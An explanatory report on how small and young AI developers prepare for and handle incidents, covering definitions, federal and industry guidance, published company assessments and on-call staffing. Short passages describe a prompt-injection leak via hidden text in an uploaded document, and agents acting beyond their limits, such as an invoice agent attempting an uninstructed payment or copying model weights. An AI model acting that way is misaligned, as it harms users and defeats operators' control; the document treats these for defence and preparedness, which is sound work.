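# Incident response maturity at small and young AI developers

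## What incident response means and who counts as a small or young developer

Incident response is the work an organisation does when one of its systems causes harm or behaves in ways it should not. Staff have to detect the problem, judge how serious it is, stop it, tell the people who need to know, and prevent a repeat. The term comes from computer security, where it mostly refers to break-ins and outages. Its meaning is broader for AI products, because a chatbot or automated agent can hurt someone even when nobody has broken in and no software has failed in the usual sense.

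In an invented but ordinary case, a nine-person company runs a chat assistant that helps patients keep track of their medicines. On a Saturday evening, a customer's daughter writes to the support address to say that the assistant told her father to double his dose of blood thinner, that he did, and that he is now in hospital. The engineer who changed the assistant's instructions on Thursday is on a flight. The assistant runs on a model that the company rents from a much larger firm. Nobody on duty knows whether other patients received the same advice or who has the authority to switch the product off.

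### Incidents, near misses, vulnerabilities and harm reports

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone attacked it. If the assistant did give that advice and the father followed it, the company has an incident. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, such as the same advice going to a patient whose pharmacist caught the error. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, such as wording that makes the assistant drop its safety instructions. A harm report is a message from a user, relative, customer or bystander saying that the product hurt someone or nearly did. The daughter's email is a harm report even if the company later finds that the assistant gave the correct dose and her father misread it.

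The terms overlap because incidents and near misses are events, a vulnerability is a property of a system, and a harm report is a message. Suppose a security researcher tells the company that a hidden line of text in an uploaded document makes the assistant reveal another customer's conversation. That is a vulnerability. If the logs show that a stranger used the same trick a month ago, the company also has an incident and needs to tell the people whose conversations leaked. A company that files the researcher's message as a software bug will probably fix the flaw without ever searching the logs. If an agent that handles invoices tries to pay a supplier without being told to, and the bank's transfer limit stops the payment, the event is a near miss. If the agent got that far only because it held a password it didn't need, the system also has a vulnerability.

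US officials have made a related distinction, based on whether the AI was the target or the source of the trouble. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, proposes two working categories. The first is attacks on AI systems, such as model theft, poisoned training data and prompt injection (instructions planted in material that a model reads). The second is harm from misuse or malfunction, with examples that range from help with a bioweapon to a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions. Here, "incident" covers both. A support worker reading a complaint often cannot tell which has happened.

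Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly on whether they include near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes "near harm" events, while the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts only events that led to harm. Laws that require firms to notify authorities mostly use even narrower categories. The paper also lists as an open problem whether to count a failure that recurs, or that reaches many people through separate products, as one incident or many. Totals from different collections are therefore hard to compare.

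Harm reports deserve their own name because automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. A company with fewer monitors than a cloud provider presumably depends on people for a larger share. Some harms leave no technical trace. On the medicine company's servers, the answer that put the father in hospital looks the same as a harmless one.

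### The five stages of a response

Security teams usually describe incident response as a cycle. The current US federal version for AI is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST issued in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It contains ten voluntary practices in five stages and builds on the general guidance for cybersecurity incidents that NIST revised in April 2025.

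The first stage, prepare, covers everything a firm does before an incident. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, limiting its network connections to an approved list where possible, and building a way to block or terminate its activity quickly. They also recommend setting criteria for scoring severity, running drills, and giving outsiders a way to report problems. For the medicine company, preparation would have meant deciding in advance who had the authority to switch the assistant off on a Saturday.

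Detection means monitoring for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work and are secure. The medicine company detected nothing for two days, until a relative noticed the problem.

The respond stage includes keeping and analysing evidence and shutting down the undesired activity, and these two jobs can conflict. The agencies list evidence before shutdown. The company cannot wait for a full analysis while patients are still reading bad advice, but it can save the conversation and a copy of Thursday's instructions in minutes, and without them nobody will be able to establish the cause. It can then go back to Wednesday's version.

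In the agencies' scheme, recovery means verifying and strengthening containment before the system resumes work. The company might test the restored assistant on several hundred dosing questions before reopening it to patients. Reporting means coordinating with affected parties, notifying government, and sharing information publicly. It can start before the other work is finished. The company may need to phone other patients while its engineers are still working out which version is safe, and the agencies ask organisations to consult all the practices continuously.

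The document's stages transfer well to a small firm, but its definitions and intended readership do so less well. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote about "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or security measures its operator imposed. The category includes actions outside computing, such as making unauthorised payments or moving physical machinery. It excludes actions that an attacker induces through prompt injection, because the agencies treat those as instructed. It would probably exclude the doubled dose too, since the assistant was doing its assigned job, though badly.

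The agencies addressed the practices mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but said they may also apply to those who deploy such agents. In a trade-press report, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, gHale (2026) described the focus as especially on models before deployment and models with reduced safeguards. But in its press release, NSA (2026) urged all organisations that use the technology to adopt the practices. The content suits the narrower audience better. A nine-person company that rents its model has little use for advice on stopping agents from copying model weights (the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves), though it can use the advice on severity criteria, drills and a reporting channel almost unchanged.

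In the document's title, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence, not a machine that outperforms people. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to the executive branch's official documents other than statutes and keeps the existing legal definition of AI, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people set, which includes the medicine assistant and would include a spam filter. Anyone searching for federal guidance now has to try both terms. For example, the May workshop's slides use "AI incidents", but the workshop report NIST published in November uses "SI incidents".

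The federal work is still unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced that report, lists areas for future work that include a clearer division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users, and new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents.

### Response, reporting and information sharing

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes incident response from incident reporting, two terms people often use interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The brief describes response as the real-time work of containing an incident, limiting its effects and recovering from it. The developer's own technical, legal and security staff do most of this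 work. Reporting is a one-way, formal notice to a public authority after an event that meets set criteria. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of findings and warnings among developers, researchers and governments, which needs no triggering event and depends on trust.

When the medicine company withdraws Thursday's instructions, it is responding. If a law requires it to tell a regulator about the hospital admission, that is reporting. If it warns other makers of health assistants that a certain phrasing of instructions produces wrong doses, it is sharing information. The daughter's email is a harm report, which the developer receives and which is separate from all three. An incident report is one the developer sends to an authority. The federal agencies' "report" stage is broader than the Forum's term because it includes contact with affected parties and the public.

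The Forum warned that requiring developers to report incidents does not by itself make them able to handle them. A firm can notify a regulator on time while its product keeps giving the same advice. The Forum also argued that most near misses should be shared voluntarily, because broad mandatory triggers would bury serious cases under minor ones. Its members have an interest in narrow reporting duties, and the argument depends on a voluntary channel existing. The Forum's own sharing agreement, signed in March 2025, began with its six member companies. A small developer outside such an agreement may have nobody to share a near miss with.

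### Small firms and young firms

"Small" has a legal meaning in the European Union. Under a 2003 European Commission recommendation, a small firm must meet a limit on headcount and a limit on either annual turnover or balance-sheet total.

| Category | Staff | Annual turnover | or balance-sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | fewer than 10 | up to €2 million | up to €2 million |
| Small | fewer than 50 | up to €10 million | up to €10 million |
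| Medium | fewer than 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |

With nine staff, the medicine company is a micro-enterprise if its finances are also small enough. Most businesses are this size or smaller. The United States has 34.8 million small businesses, and 81.9% of them have no paid employees besides their owners, according to government figures in NIST's *Just Published* (2026). The bulletin announced a guide for those firms, with templates and worksheets, but the guide covers general cybersecurity and simple IT.

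A "young" developer has been operating for a few years at most. It can still have hundreds of employees, ample investment and millions of users, while a small developer can be a twenty-year-old firm that recently added a chatbot to its accounting software. The small firm may have nobody to respond to incidents at weekends. Even with plenty of staff, a young firm may have no incident response procedure, because nothing serious has happened to it yet and its product changes every week.

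Neither measure shows how many people a failure could affect. When Facebook agreed to buy Instagram in April 2012, the photo-sharing service was less than two years old and had 13 employees, no revenue and about 30 million users. Its headcount and revenue would have made it a small enterprise under the EU limits. A developer can distribute software to new users at almost no cost, so its staff need not grow with its audience. It may not know how many people use its model if other companies build the model into their own products.

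How many people use a product and what they rely on it for are a better guide to the response capacity its developer needs than payroll or age. An assistant with 400 users who all take blood thinners can do more damage than a photo filter with four million users. Payroll does give some indication of what the developer can afford, so the capacity it needs often doesn't match the capacity it can pay for.

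### What each kind of developer can change

A firm's options in an emergency depend heavily on how it obtained its model. Some developers train their own. Others fine-tune an existing model, training it further on their own examples. Many rent a model through an API, a connection over which their software sends text to the upstream provider's computers and receives the model's answer. Some publish open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model.

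| Developer | Can change quickly | Cannot quickly change |
|---|---|---|
| Trains its own model | Which version it serves; instructions, filters, tools, user access | Behaviour the model learned in training |
| Fine-tunes a model | Its own fine-tuned version; instructions, filters, tools, user access | Flaws inherited from the original model |
| Rents through an API | Instructions, filters, tools, user access; which of the available models it calls | The rented model itself, and the provider's timetable for altering or retiring it |
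| Publishes open weights | The download page, the documentation, any service it hosts itself | Copies already on other people's machines |

The medicine company can restore its old instructions within minutes. If the fault is in the rented model, it can only add filters, switch to another model or close the feature, and then ask the provider to investigate. A developer that trained its own model does not depend on a provider, but retraining is slow, so in the first hours it also relies on older versions and filters. The publisher of open weights has the least control. It can release a corrected model and a warning, but it cannot make anyone install the model or read the warning, and it has no logs from copies that run elsewhere.

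A developer can hold more than one of these positions at once. A start-up may fine-tune somebody else's open-weight model, host it for paying customers and also publish the fine-tuned weights. It can then roll back its own service the same evening, but it can't recall the copies others have downloaded. Evidence is also divided. Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an incident can be spread across partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, none of which sees them all.

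### Maturity

Maturity is how far a firm has assigned a process, written it down, practised it and checked it, so that it doesn't depend on one person's effort. It can be described in five levels, each adding to the one before. At the first, response is improvised, and whoever happens to read the daughter's email does what seems best. At the second, a named person has the job and a deputy covers absences. At the third, the firm has written down what the person on duty may do, including how to restore an earlier version and whom to telephone at the upstream provider. At the fourth, staff have practised the steps and found problems, such as a deputy's account that lacks a necessary permission. At the fifth, someone other than the plan's author checks that the plan works and that the firm has fixed the problems staff found in practice.

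The federal practices include most of these steps, among them drills, tests of the controls before use, and partnerships with independent auditors. The Frontier Model Forum also says that organisations with playbooks, tested escalation procedures and existing outside contacts respond better than those that build such things under pressure. The Forum bases this judgement on experience in other fields and offers no measurements, but the reasoning is hard to fault, since a missing permission does much more harm late on a weekend night than on a weekday afternoon.

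A firm with few staff can still be above the lowest maturity level. Two founders who have each used a one-page checklist to switch their product off and on again, while the other watched, are at a higher level than a company of two hundred with a forty-page plan that nobody has opened since an investor asked for it. Assessors can turn these levels into scores, but a firm may be at different levels for different tasks. The two founders, for example, may be able to shut the product down quickly but not know which authority to notify.

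## What is known about how ready these developers are

No one appears to have surveyed a representative sample of small AI developers about their incident processes, such as who reads a harm report or who may switch the product off. The available evidence consists of general business surveys, a study of individual developers, reviews of policies that mostly large companies publish, and collections of news stories. A count of 264 AI vendors covers only their policies on vulnerability reports from outside researchers. This evidence makes it likely that most small developers have no written and practised incident response, but it is not enough to estimate what percentage.

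Ordinary businesses give a rough base rate. In the UK government's 2024 Cyber Security Breaches Survey, which randomly sampled 2,000 businesses, 22% had a formal incident response plan, compared with 55% of medium-sized businesses and 73% of large ones. Most British businesses have fewer than ten staff, and the government weights its results to match, so the 22% mostly describes very small firms.

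AI developers could do better or worse than the businesses surveyed. They employ more technical people than a typical shop or builder, but many are only a few years old. The survey also concerns cyber attacks, so a firm with a plan for stolen passwords could truthfully answer yes and still have no plan for a chatbot that recommends a dangerous drug dose. A written plan puts a firm at only the third of the five maturity levels, since the firm may never have practised it.

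### What developers report about their own work

The study that comes closest to covering small developers is about people who build products on models that others trained. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Lin and colleagues interviewed 18 of these developers for about an hour each, surveyed another 86, and sorted 874 AI Incident Database entries by type of failure. Five interviewees worked in small organisations, three in medium-sized ones, seven in large ones and three on open-source projects.

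Survey respondents rated the attention they gave to eight safety practices, on a scale from 1 (not done at all) to 4 (a critical task). Checking the quality of training data scored highest, at 3.25. Collecting users' feedback about safety scored lowest, at 2.86, and 12.8% of respondents never did it. The difference is modest, but it suggests that these developers put more work into a product before release than into learning about problems afterwards. Automated monitoring probably doesn't compensate for this, because 85% agreed that a lack of systems for tracking live software was a problem. One interviewee wanted a dashboard that would reveal safety failures before users complained.

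The developers also seem to worry least about a common kind of failure. In 30.9% of the 874 incidents, people had used a system for something it was not meant for, or had relied on it too much. Respondents rated this the least important of eight concerns, though its rating was still 4.21 out of 5. A developer who sees over-reliance as the user's mistake may close a harm report that deserves investigation. That last point is an inference, because Gao and colleagues could not link the incidents to the developers they surveyed.

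None of the study's eight practices is a response plan, a severity scale or a way to shut a product down, so it is less useful on response itself. The sample is also weak evidence about small firms. For the interviews, the researchers contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and gave priority to people from larger organisations. Thirteen took part, and the other five interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts. The survey respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the published results do not separate them by firm size.

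One comparison in the paper shows how hard it is to draw conclusions about organisation size from so few participants. A developer in a small team relied on a spoken agreement that devices holding sensitive data would stay in the office. Company policy required another developer to encrypt data before transferring it. Gao and colleagues present this as a difference between a small team and a large company, but they list both developers as working in small organisations.

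### What companies publish about incidents

Evidence about whole companies comes mainly from the documents they publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research nonprofit SaferAI, 2025) rates the frameworks in which twelve developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks. The companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish these frameworks. One of the 65 criteria is whether a company has defined escalation procedures for incidents, meaning who takes over as a case becomes more serious. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention the subject, and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps.

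The median score on that criterion was 25%. Nvidia, the chipmaker, scored highest at 75%, largely because it commits to regular safety drills. Google DeepMind and Microsoft scored 0%. The two companies closest in size to small developers were Magic and Cohere. Magic, a start-up that builds models for programming, scored 25%, the same as OpenAI. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, scored 0%.

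Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published monitoring practices of eleven of the same companies. About half described a dedicated framework for responding to and investigating incidents. Eight explicitly offered rewards to people who find security flaws, while six described a general channel for reporting problems. Magic, Cohere and Google DeepMind were among those that had a route for security researchers but mentioned no general channel, so a customer who wants to report harm to a person may not know where to write.

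The most recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Institute collected evidence on nine companies, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas. One of the ten indicators under "information sharing" is a company's record and commitments on reporting serious incidents to governments and peers. A new indicator under "current harms" covers how companies responded to major safety incidents.

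Young companies got both the highest and the lowest grades for information sharing. Anthropic, founded in 2021, got a B+, while DeepSeek and Mistral, both founded in 2023, got a D-. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B-, Meta got a D+, and xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D. Age and size don't explain the grades well, since Meta and Alibaba are far larger and older than Anthropic.

The grades are also an imprecise measure of incident reporting. The same area covers whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, signed various voluntary agreements, and endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so a company could report every serious incident and still get a D. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the Institute published only the combined grade. The Institute did credit Z.ai, a Chinese developer with an overall grade of D-, with "some meaningful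 incident-response infrastructure". But Z.ai was the only one of the five lowest-ranked companies to answer the Institute's questionnaire, so the other four may have similar arrangements that reviewers didn't know about.

The table compares the three assessments for the eleven companies that appear in at least two of the assessments. The middle column shows how many of eight practices, such as reporting channels and output monitoring, each company explicitly describes.

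| Company | Escalation procedures (Stelling and colleagues) | Practices described, out of 8 (Sidhu and colleagues) | Information sharing (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 75% | 6 | not graded |
| Anthropic | 50% | 5 | B+ |
| G42 | 50% | 5 | not graded |
| xAI | 50% | 4 | D |
| Amazon | 25% | 6 | not graded |
| OpenAI | 25% | 5 | B- |
| Magic | 25% | 1 | not graded |
| Meta | 10% | 0 | D+ |
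| Microsoft | 0% | 6 | not graded |
| Cohere | 0% | 3 | not graded |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 2 | B- |

The columns often differ. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft zero for escalation, yet Sidhu and colleagues found that it had published a response plan that includes crisis managers and forensic investigators. The findings differ largely because Stelling and colleagues considered only the safety frameworks, while Sidhu and colleagues also considered material such as Microsoft's portal for security researchers. Anyone assessing a developer from its documents should therefore read more than its safety framework.

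None of this describes the typical small developer. All eleven companies build their own models, and even Magic is unusual among start-ups in having published a framework. Mistral, Inflection AI, Minimax, 01.AI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) are young companies that had made the Seoul promise, but they are missing from the ratings because Stelling and colleagues found no published framework from any of them. Counting those absences as zeros would lower the average for young developers.

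### Why published policies differ from practice

A published policy can make a company look better prepared than it is. xAI had committed to sharing the results of its model evaluations, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual document that reports them. Stelling and colleagues checked only whether a framework describes a process, and could not judge whether the process would work. A start-up can copy a good escalation procedure from a larger company in an afternoon, but finding people to carry it out at weekends takes much longer.

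Companies outside the leading five developers scored best on 16 of the 65 criteria. This may mean that smaller competitors have good ideas that the leaders could adopt. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies under less scrutiny may instead find it easier to publish ambitious promises because nobody presses them to deliver. They did not test either explanation. Some documents may also serve mainly to protect the company. One developer told Gao and colleagues that disclaimers were a way to avoid responsibility when a product failed.

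A company may also have a good process and say little about it, partly for legal reasons. California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI developers, allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own published framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. By August, the wording had changed to "may notify". Outsiders cannot tell from this change whether the company's staff would act differently.

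Small firms have even less reason to publish, because frameworks deal with catastrophes such as biological weapons, which have little to do with the work of a company that makes a medicine reminder. The two founders with the one-page checklist would score zero in all three assessments because they have not published it. National rules also affect what developers publish. Chinese regulations put less emphasis on voluntary public documents, so the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law to help them read the evidence fairly. The institute still concedes that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

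A small developer's published policy, however impressive, is weak evidence that it can respond to an incident. The lack of a published policy is probably even weaker evidence that it can't, because so few small firms publish anything. Someone who needs to know has to ask for records of a real incident or a drill.

### What companies did after incidents

News reports show behaviour rather than promises. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from three public repositories of AI incidents, each represented by one media article. They used a language model to extract the reported responses and classified 6,893 of the entries. They began with an existing list of risk mitigations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and found that it left out much of what happens after a failure. So they added four categories:

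- corrective and restrictive actions
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
- financial, economic and market controls
- avoidance and denial

These additions made up 37% to 42% of the labels assigned, depending on the repository, and at least one appeared in more than three-quarters of the classified entries. Standard lists of safety measures are therefore a poor guide to what happens publicly after an incident. A company that has prepared only technical fixes will probably also face lawyers, regulators or angry customers, and will have to decide quickly whether to admit the problem.

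Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial can prolong harm by delaying information that regulators, courts and the public need in order to act. They base this argument on theories of accidents and crisis communication, and did not measure how long harm lasted when companies denied a problem. The argument is still plausible, because a company that publicly insists its product works will find it awkward to withdraw the product soon afterward.

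Many of the recorded responses came from someone other than the developer, so the data show less about developers than the totals suggest. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case that the paper discusses, a US court fined two lawyers and their firm for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The court's fine penalized users of the product and does not show what the developer did about invented citations. The researchers also did not check whether the actions reported in articles took place or worked, so the data may include promises that companies never kept.

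The categories sort actions, not companies, so the overall shares do not show whether small firms withdraw products sooner or deny problems more often than large ones. Media coverage would also distort such a comparison, because reporters write about products that readers have heard of, and a failure at a company with 400 customers may never reach a newspaper. The repositories will therefore tend to contain few small developers, mostly ones whose failures were bad enough to make news.

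Incident totals are weak evidence of readiness because they include only reported incidents. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). More incidents, more products in use, or more press attention would each produce such a rise. Using language models to sort the reports is probably a smaller problem than unreported incidents, which no sorting can recover. In a pilot for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), leading models came close to human agreement when they sorted incidents by detailed type of risk, but did much worse on the EU AI Act's risk levels. With better instructions, one model matched or beat the human level on all five classification schemes tested.

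### How well the usual explanations hold up

People who write about small AI firms commonly blame weak preparation on a lack of money, staff or experience, on start-ups' focus on growth, or on customers who don't ask about safety. No study in this area compares these factors with how well firms respond to incidents. The nearest figures come from Gao and colleagues, who asked their 86 respondents how strongly they agreed with eleven statements about obstacles to AI safety. The answers measure opinions about safety work in general, at firms of all sizes.

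A shortage of people has the most support. It tied for the highest average score, at 4.26 out of 5, and 83% of respondents agreed that it was a problem. But they meant a shortage of AI safety specialists and staff to prepare good data. A company could hire both and still have nobody to answer urgent messages outside working hours.

Lack of money and time ranked second from bottom, at 4.00, although 74% still agreed. One interviewee at a small company said it did not have a big budget. The difference between the two scores is too small to show that money matters less, and money also pays for staff. But money alone is not enough to produce a published procedure. Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft are among the best-funded developers, and they scored 10% or less on escalation.

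Stelling and colleagues suggest instead that such low scores mainly reflect a failure to adopt known practices, most of which banks, airlines and nuclear plants worked out long ago. A company that copied the best provisions from each of its competitors would have scored 75% on governance, while the median company scored 20%. If Stelling and colleagues are right, a small developer can borrow most of what it needs. The ratings can't confirm this, because a practice that suits Nvidia may not suit a nine-person firm.

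The evidence on inexperience is mixed. In the survey, 86% of respondents agreed that gaps in technical knowledge were an obstacle, and almost half had only one or two years of experience with deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. But Gao and colleagues did not report whether the newer developers had weaker practices. Anthropic's grades show that a young firm can do comparatively well, though Anthropic had far more money and staff than most firms of its age. A company's age is also a poor measure of its staff's experience, since a founder may have handled many incidents at a previous employer.

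Most of what is known about the pressure to grow comes from older interviews. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people at start-ups and other organisations with limited resources, some of whom worried that their organisation would not survive. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at early-stage AI start-ups. Many cared about scientific rigour but dealt with outsiders who could not judge it or cared more about business results. Both studies came before ChatGPT and the many small companies that now rent a model and sell a product within weeks. The pressure has probably not eased since, but nobody has measured its effect on incident response.

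The newer survey addresses growth only indirectly. Among its respondents, 64% agreed that safety measures reduce performance and 14% disagreed, the lowest average agreement of the eleven statements. But performance here meant accuracy and speed, and a slow product can still sell well.

Customer demand has the least evidence behind it, though one interview suggests that it can change what developers do. A developer who built products for banks told Gao and colleagues that these customers put privacy first, and described masking personal details before any data reached the model. The developer worked at a large organisation, and a single case proves little. No one has yet studied whether a small supplier would have a better plan for shutting down a faulty product a year after customers asked about it.

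## Preparing people, authority and records before an incident

A hypothetical company with 14 staff runs a chat assistant for people who sleep badly. Its 40,000 daily users hold 120,000 conversations a day, or about 5,000 an hour. The company fine-tuned an open-weight model on its own examples and runs it on rented cloud servers. Six of its engineers know the system well enough to be on call, which means staying near a phone and laptop outside working hours in case something breaks.

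Before an incident, the sleep company needs a named incident lead and deputy, written authority to take the assistant offline, a severity scale, a contact list, version records, logs, and a plan that staff have rehearsed. Most of this is cheap. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts to rank possible work on AI security. Incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. The experts were ranking projects for the whole field, and some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services.

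Small firms have little official guidance of their own, and for now have to cut down advice written with larger ones in mind. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's general advice for organisations of any size and mentions a small-business version only as a possibility. NIST's summary of IR 8621, the report on its May 2026 workshop, lists an update of the general advice as future work and does not mention small developers. At a separate workshop on AI and cybersecurity, participants told NIST that smaller organisations especially needed practical resources.

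### The incident lead and the authority to switch off

The incident lead decides what happens next, keeps everyone informed and makes sure somebody records what the team does. The engineer repairing the fault is usually too busy to do this well. Nelson and colleagues ask organisations only to consider naming a lead for each incident, but a small company should choose one in advance because it has no shift manager to take charge by default. It is enough to write down the names of a lead and a deputy, with a rule that at least one of them can always be reached. Without a named lead, two engineers may change the live system at once and undo each other's work, or each may assume the other is dealing with the fault.

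Someone also needs permission to turn the product off. Nelson and colleagues note that senior leaders may keep that decision for themselves, and that incident policies usually name the roles that can shut systems down. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, gives a sample division of duties in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). An engineer takes the model offline, an incident commander is accountable for the decision, and legal staff give advice. At the sleep company, getting that advice first could mean trying to reach an outside lawyer at 3 a.m. while users start another 5,000 conversations every hour, so the company would do better to tell the lawyer afterwards.

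The written authority can be three sentences long. It should allow the engineer on duty to switch off all or part of the assistant without asking anyone, require the engineer to phone the incident lead afterwards, and commit the company to not punishing anyone for a shutdown made in good faith. The City of San José's template for public agencies similarly authorises a response team in advance to take the steps it considers necessary. Without written authority, an engineer who fears blame for an outage will probably wait to reach a founder before acting.

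The engineer must also know what to put in the assistant's place. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) is a presentation of guidance from In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. It argues that every AI system needs a "Short-Term Containment Plan" before release, covering what to do with the system while people work out why it failed, which can take weeks. The sleep company's plan could be one line: restore the previous version and stop answering questions about medicines until the lead decides otherwise. A company without such a plan has to choose between leaving a faulty product running and closing it for weeks.

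The contact list also fits on a page. It should include the lead, the deputy, the founders, the lawyer, the insurer, the authorities the company may have to notify, and the cloud host's emergency line with the company's account number. Everyone on call should have a copy on their own phone, because the shared drive may be down during an incident. Without a list, a company can lose the first hour tracing a cloud account that a former employee opened.

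### How many people round-the-clock cover takes

Commonly, a primary engineer answers alerts each week, and a backup steps in if the primary does not respond. If six engineers share these two roles, each is on duty every third week.

Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter on how the company's reliability engineers keep its services running, limits on-call duty to 25% of an engineer's time. With two people on call at all times, a single site therefore needs at least eight engineers. Google accepts six per site where two sites share the work and can spare each other night shifts, though that takes twelve in total.

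| Engineers in the rota | Weeks on duty, with primary and backup | Weeks on duty, with primary only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% |
| 6 | 33% | 17% |
| 8 | 25% | 13% |

Holidays make the figures worse. If the sleep company's six engineers each take five weeks off a year, each is on duty for 37% of the weeks they work. If one resigns, that rises to 44% for the other five. The blog post *Manageable on call for companies without money printers* describes how one or two departures can make a rota intolerable, which prompts more people to leave.

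The 25% limit is a policy supported mostly by experience. In alienchow.dev's *Debugging SRE #2*, a practitioner calls six engineers the minimum and eight comfortable, and notes that Google gives no data for its number. Another practitioner's guide, *Rules for a healthy on-call rotation*, also sets the minimum at six per site, on the grounds that people on call more often than about every fifth week make little progress on other work. That calculation appears to leave out weeks spent as backup.

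Great Circle's *How often should your engineers be on call* (2018) discusses whether being on call one week in three, as at the sleep company, is reasonable. The answer depends on when alerts arrive and how much they disrupt people's work and lives. A few short calls during the working day matter little, but a long call every night soon becomes unbearable.

Google found that an incident takes six hours of work on average, including the investigation and follow-up. At one incident a week, that would be 2.5% of the sleep company's 240 weekly engineering hours. For a product with few incidents, staying within reach of a laptop is the greater burden, so being on call one week in three may be bearable if night calls are rare.

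A five-person firm cannot keep this up. Even if all five could respond, each would be on duty two weeks in every five. If only three are engineers, each would be on duty two weeks in three. Dropping the backup would cut each person's time on duty in a five-person rota to 20%, below Google's limit, but then nobody responds when the primary sleeps through an alert or is on a flight. With a single engineer, there is no rota. FireHydrant's *A Single Person On-Call “Rotation” is a Critical Vulnerability* argues that people can carry a laptop everywhere for a few days but not for weeks. FireHydrant sells incident-management software, so it has an interest in the problem, but the point is hard to dispute.

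Hiring, the obvious remedy, is usually too expensive. FireHydrant puts starting salaries for reliability engineers at around 150,000 a year, presumably in US dollars, so the sleep company would need at least $300,000 a year to go from six engineers to eight.

### Cover without a full rota

The sleep company's cheapest option is to let staff who are not engineers act as backup. If one clearly labelled button switches off the assistant, the backup only has to press it and keep phoning engineers until one answers. The eight other staff could each be backup every eighth week, and the six engineers could each be primary every sixth week, which would keep everyone well below Google's limit. The company would still have to compensate people for their evenings, as Google does with time off or extra pay.

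Automatic shutdown triggers work at any hour, but they need careful settings. Suppose a filter checks every answer for dangerous advice and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. At the sleep company, that is 120 false alarms a day, or five an hour, so shutting down at every flag would keep the assistant permanently offline. A trigger set at 50 flags in an hour would not be set off by these false alarms, but would still catch an update that spoiled 2% of conversations, even if the filter flagged only half of them. However, it would miss a single answer that put one person in hospital. An engineer might need a few days to build such a trigger, and would have to adjust it regularly as usage changes.

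The *AI incident response playbook* from RockCyber, a consultancy, argues for leaving containment to a person, because a fully automatic system needs to be about 99% sure before it acts, or it will disable important systems by mistake. That argument is strong for a product a hospital relies on, but weaker for the sleep assistant, whose users can manage without it for an hour. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some containment, but recommend that staff always be able to do it by hand as well.

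A firm can also limit its cover to working hours. Google's *On-Call* acknowledges that not every team needs to be on call, because the need depends partly on how critical the system is. Staff would then cover 40 hours a week instead of 168. But from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, users of the sleep assistant would start about 320,000 conversations with nobody watching. The company could reduce the risk by offering only relaxation exercises and prewritten advice outside working hours, with no answers about medicines. This would make the product worse at night, when people who can't sleep most want to use it.

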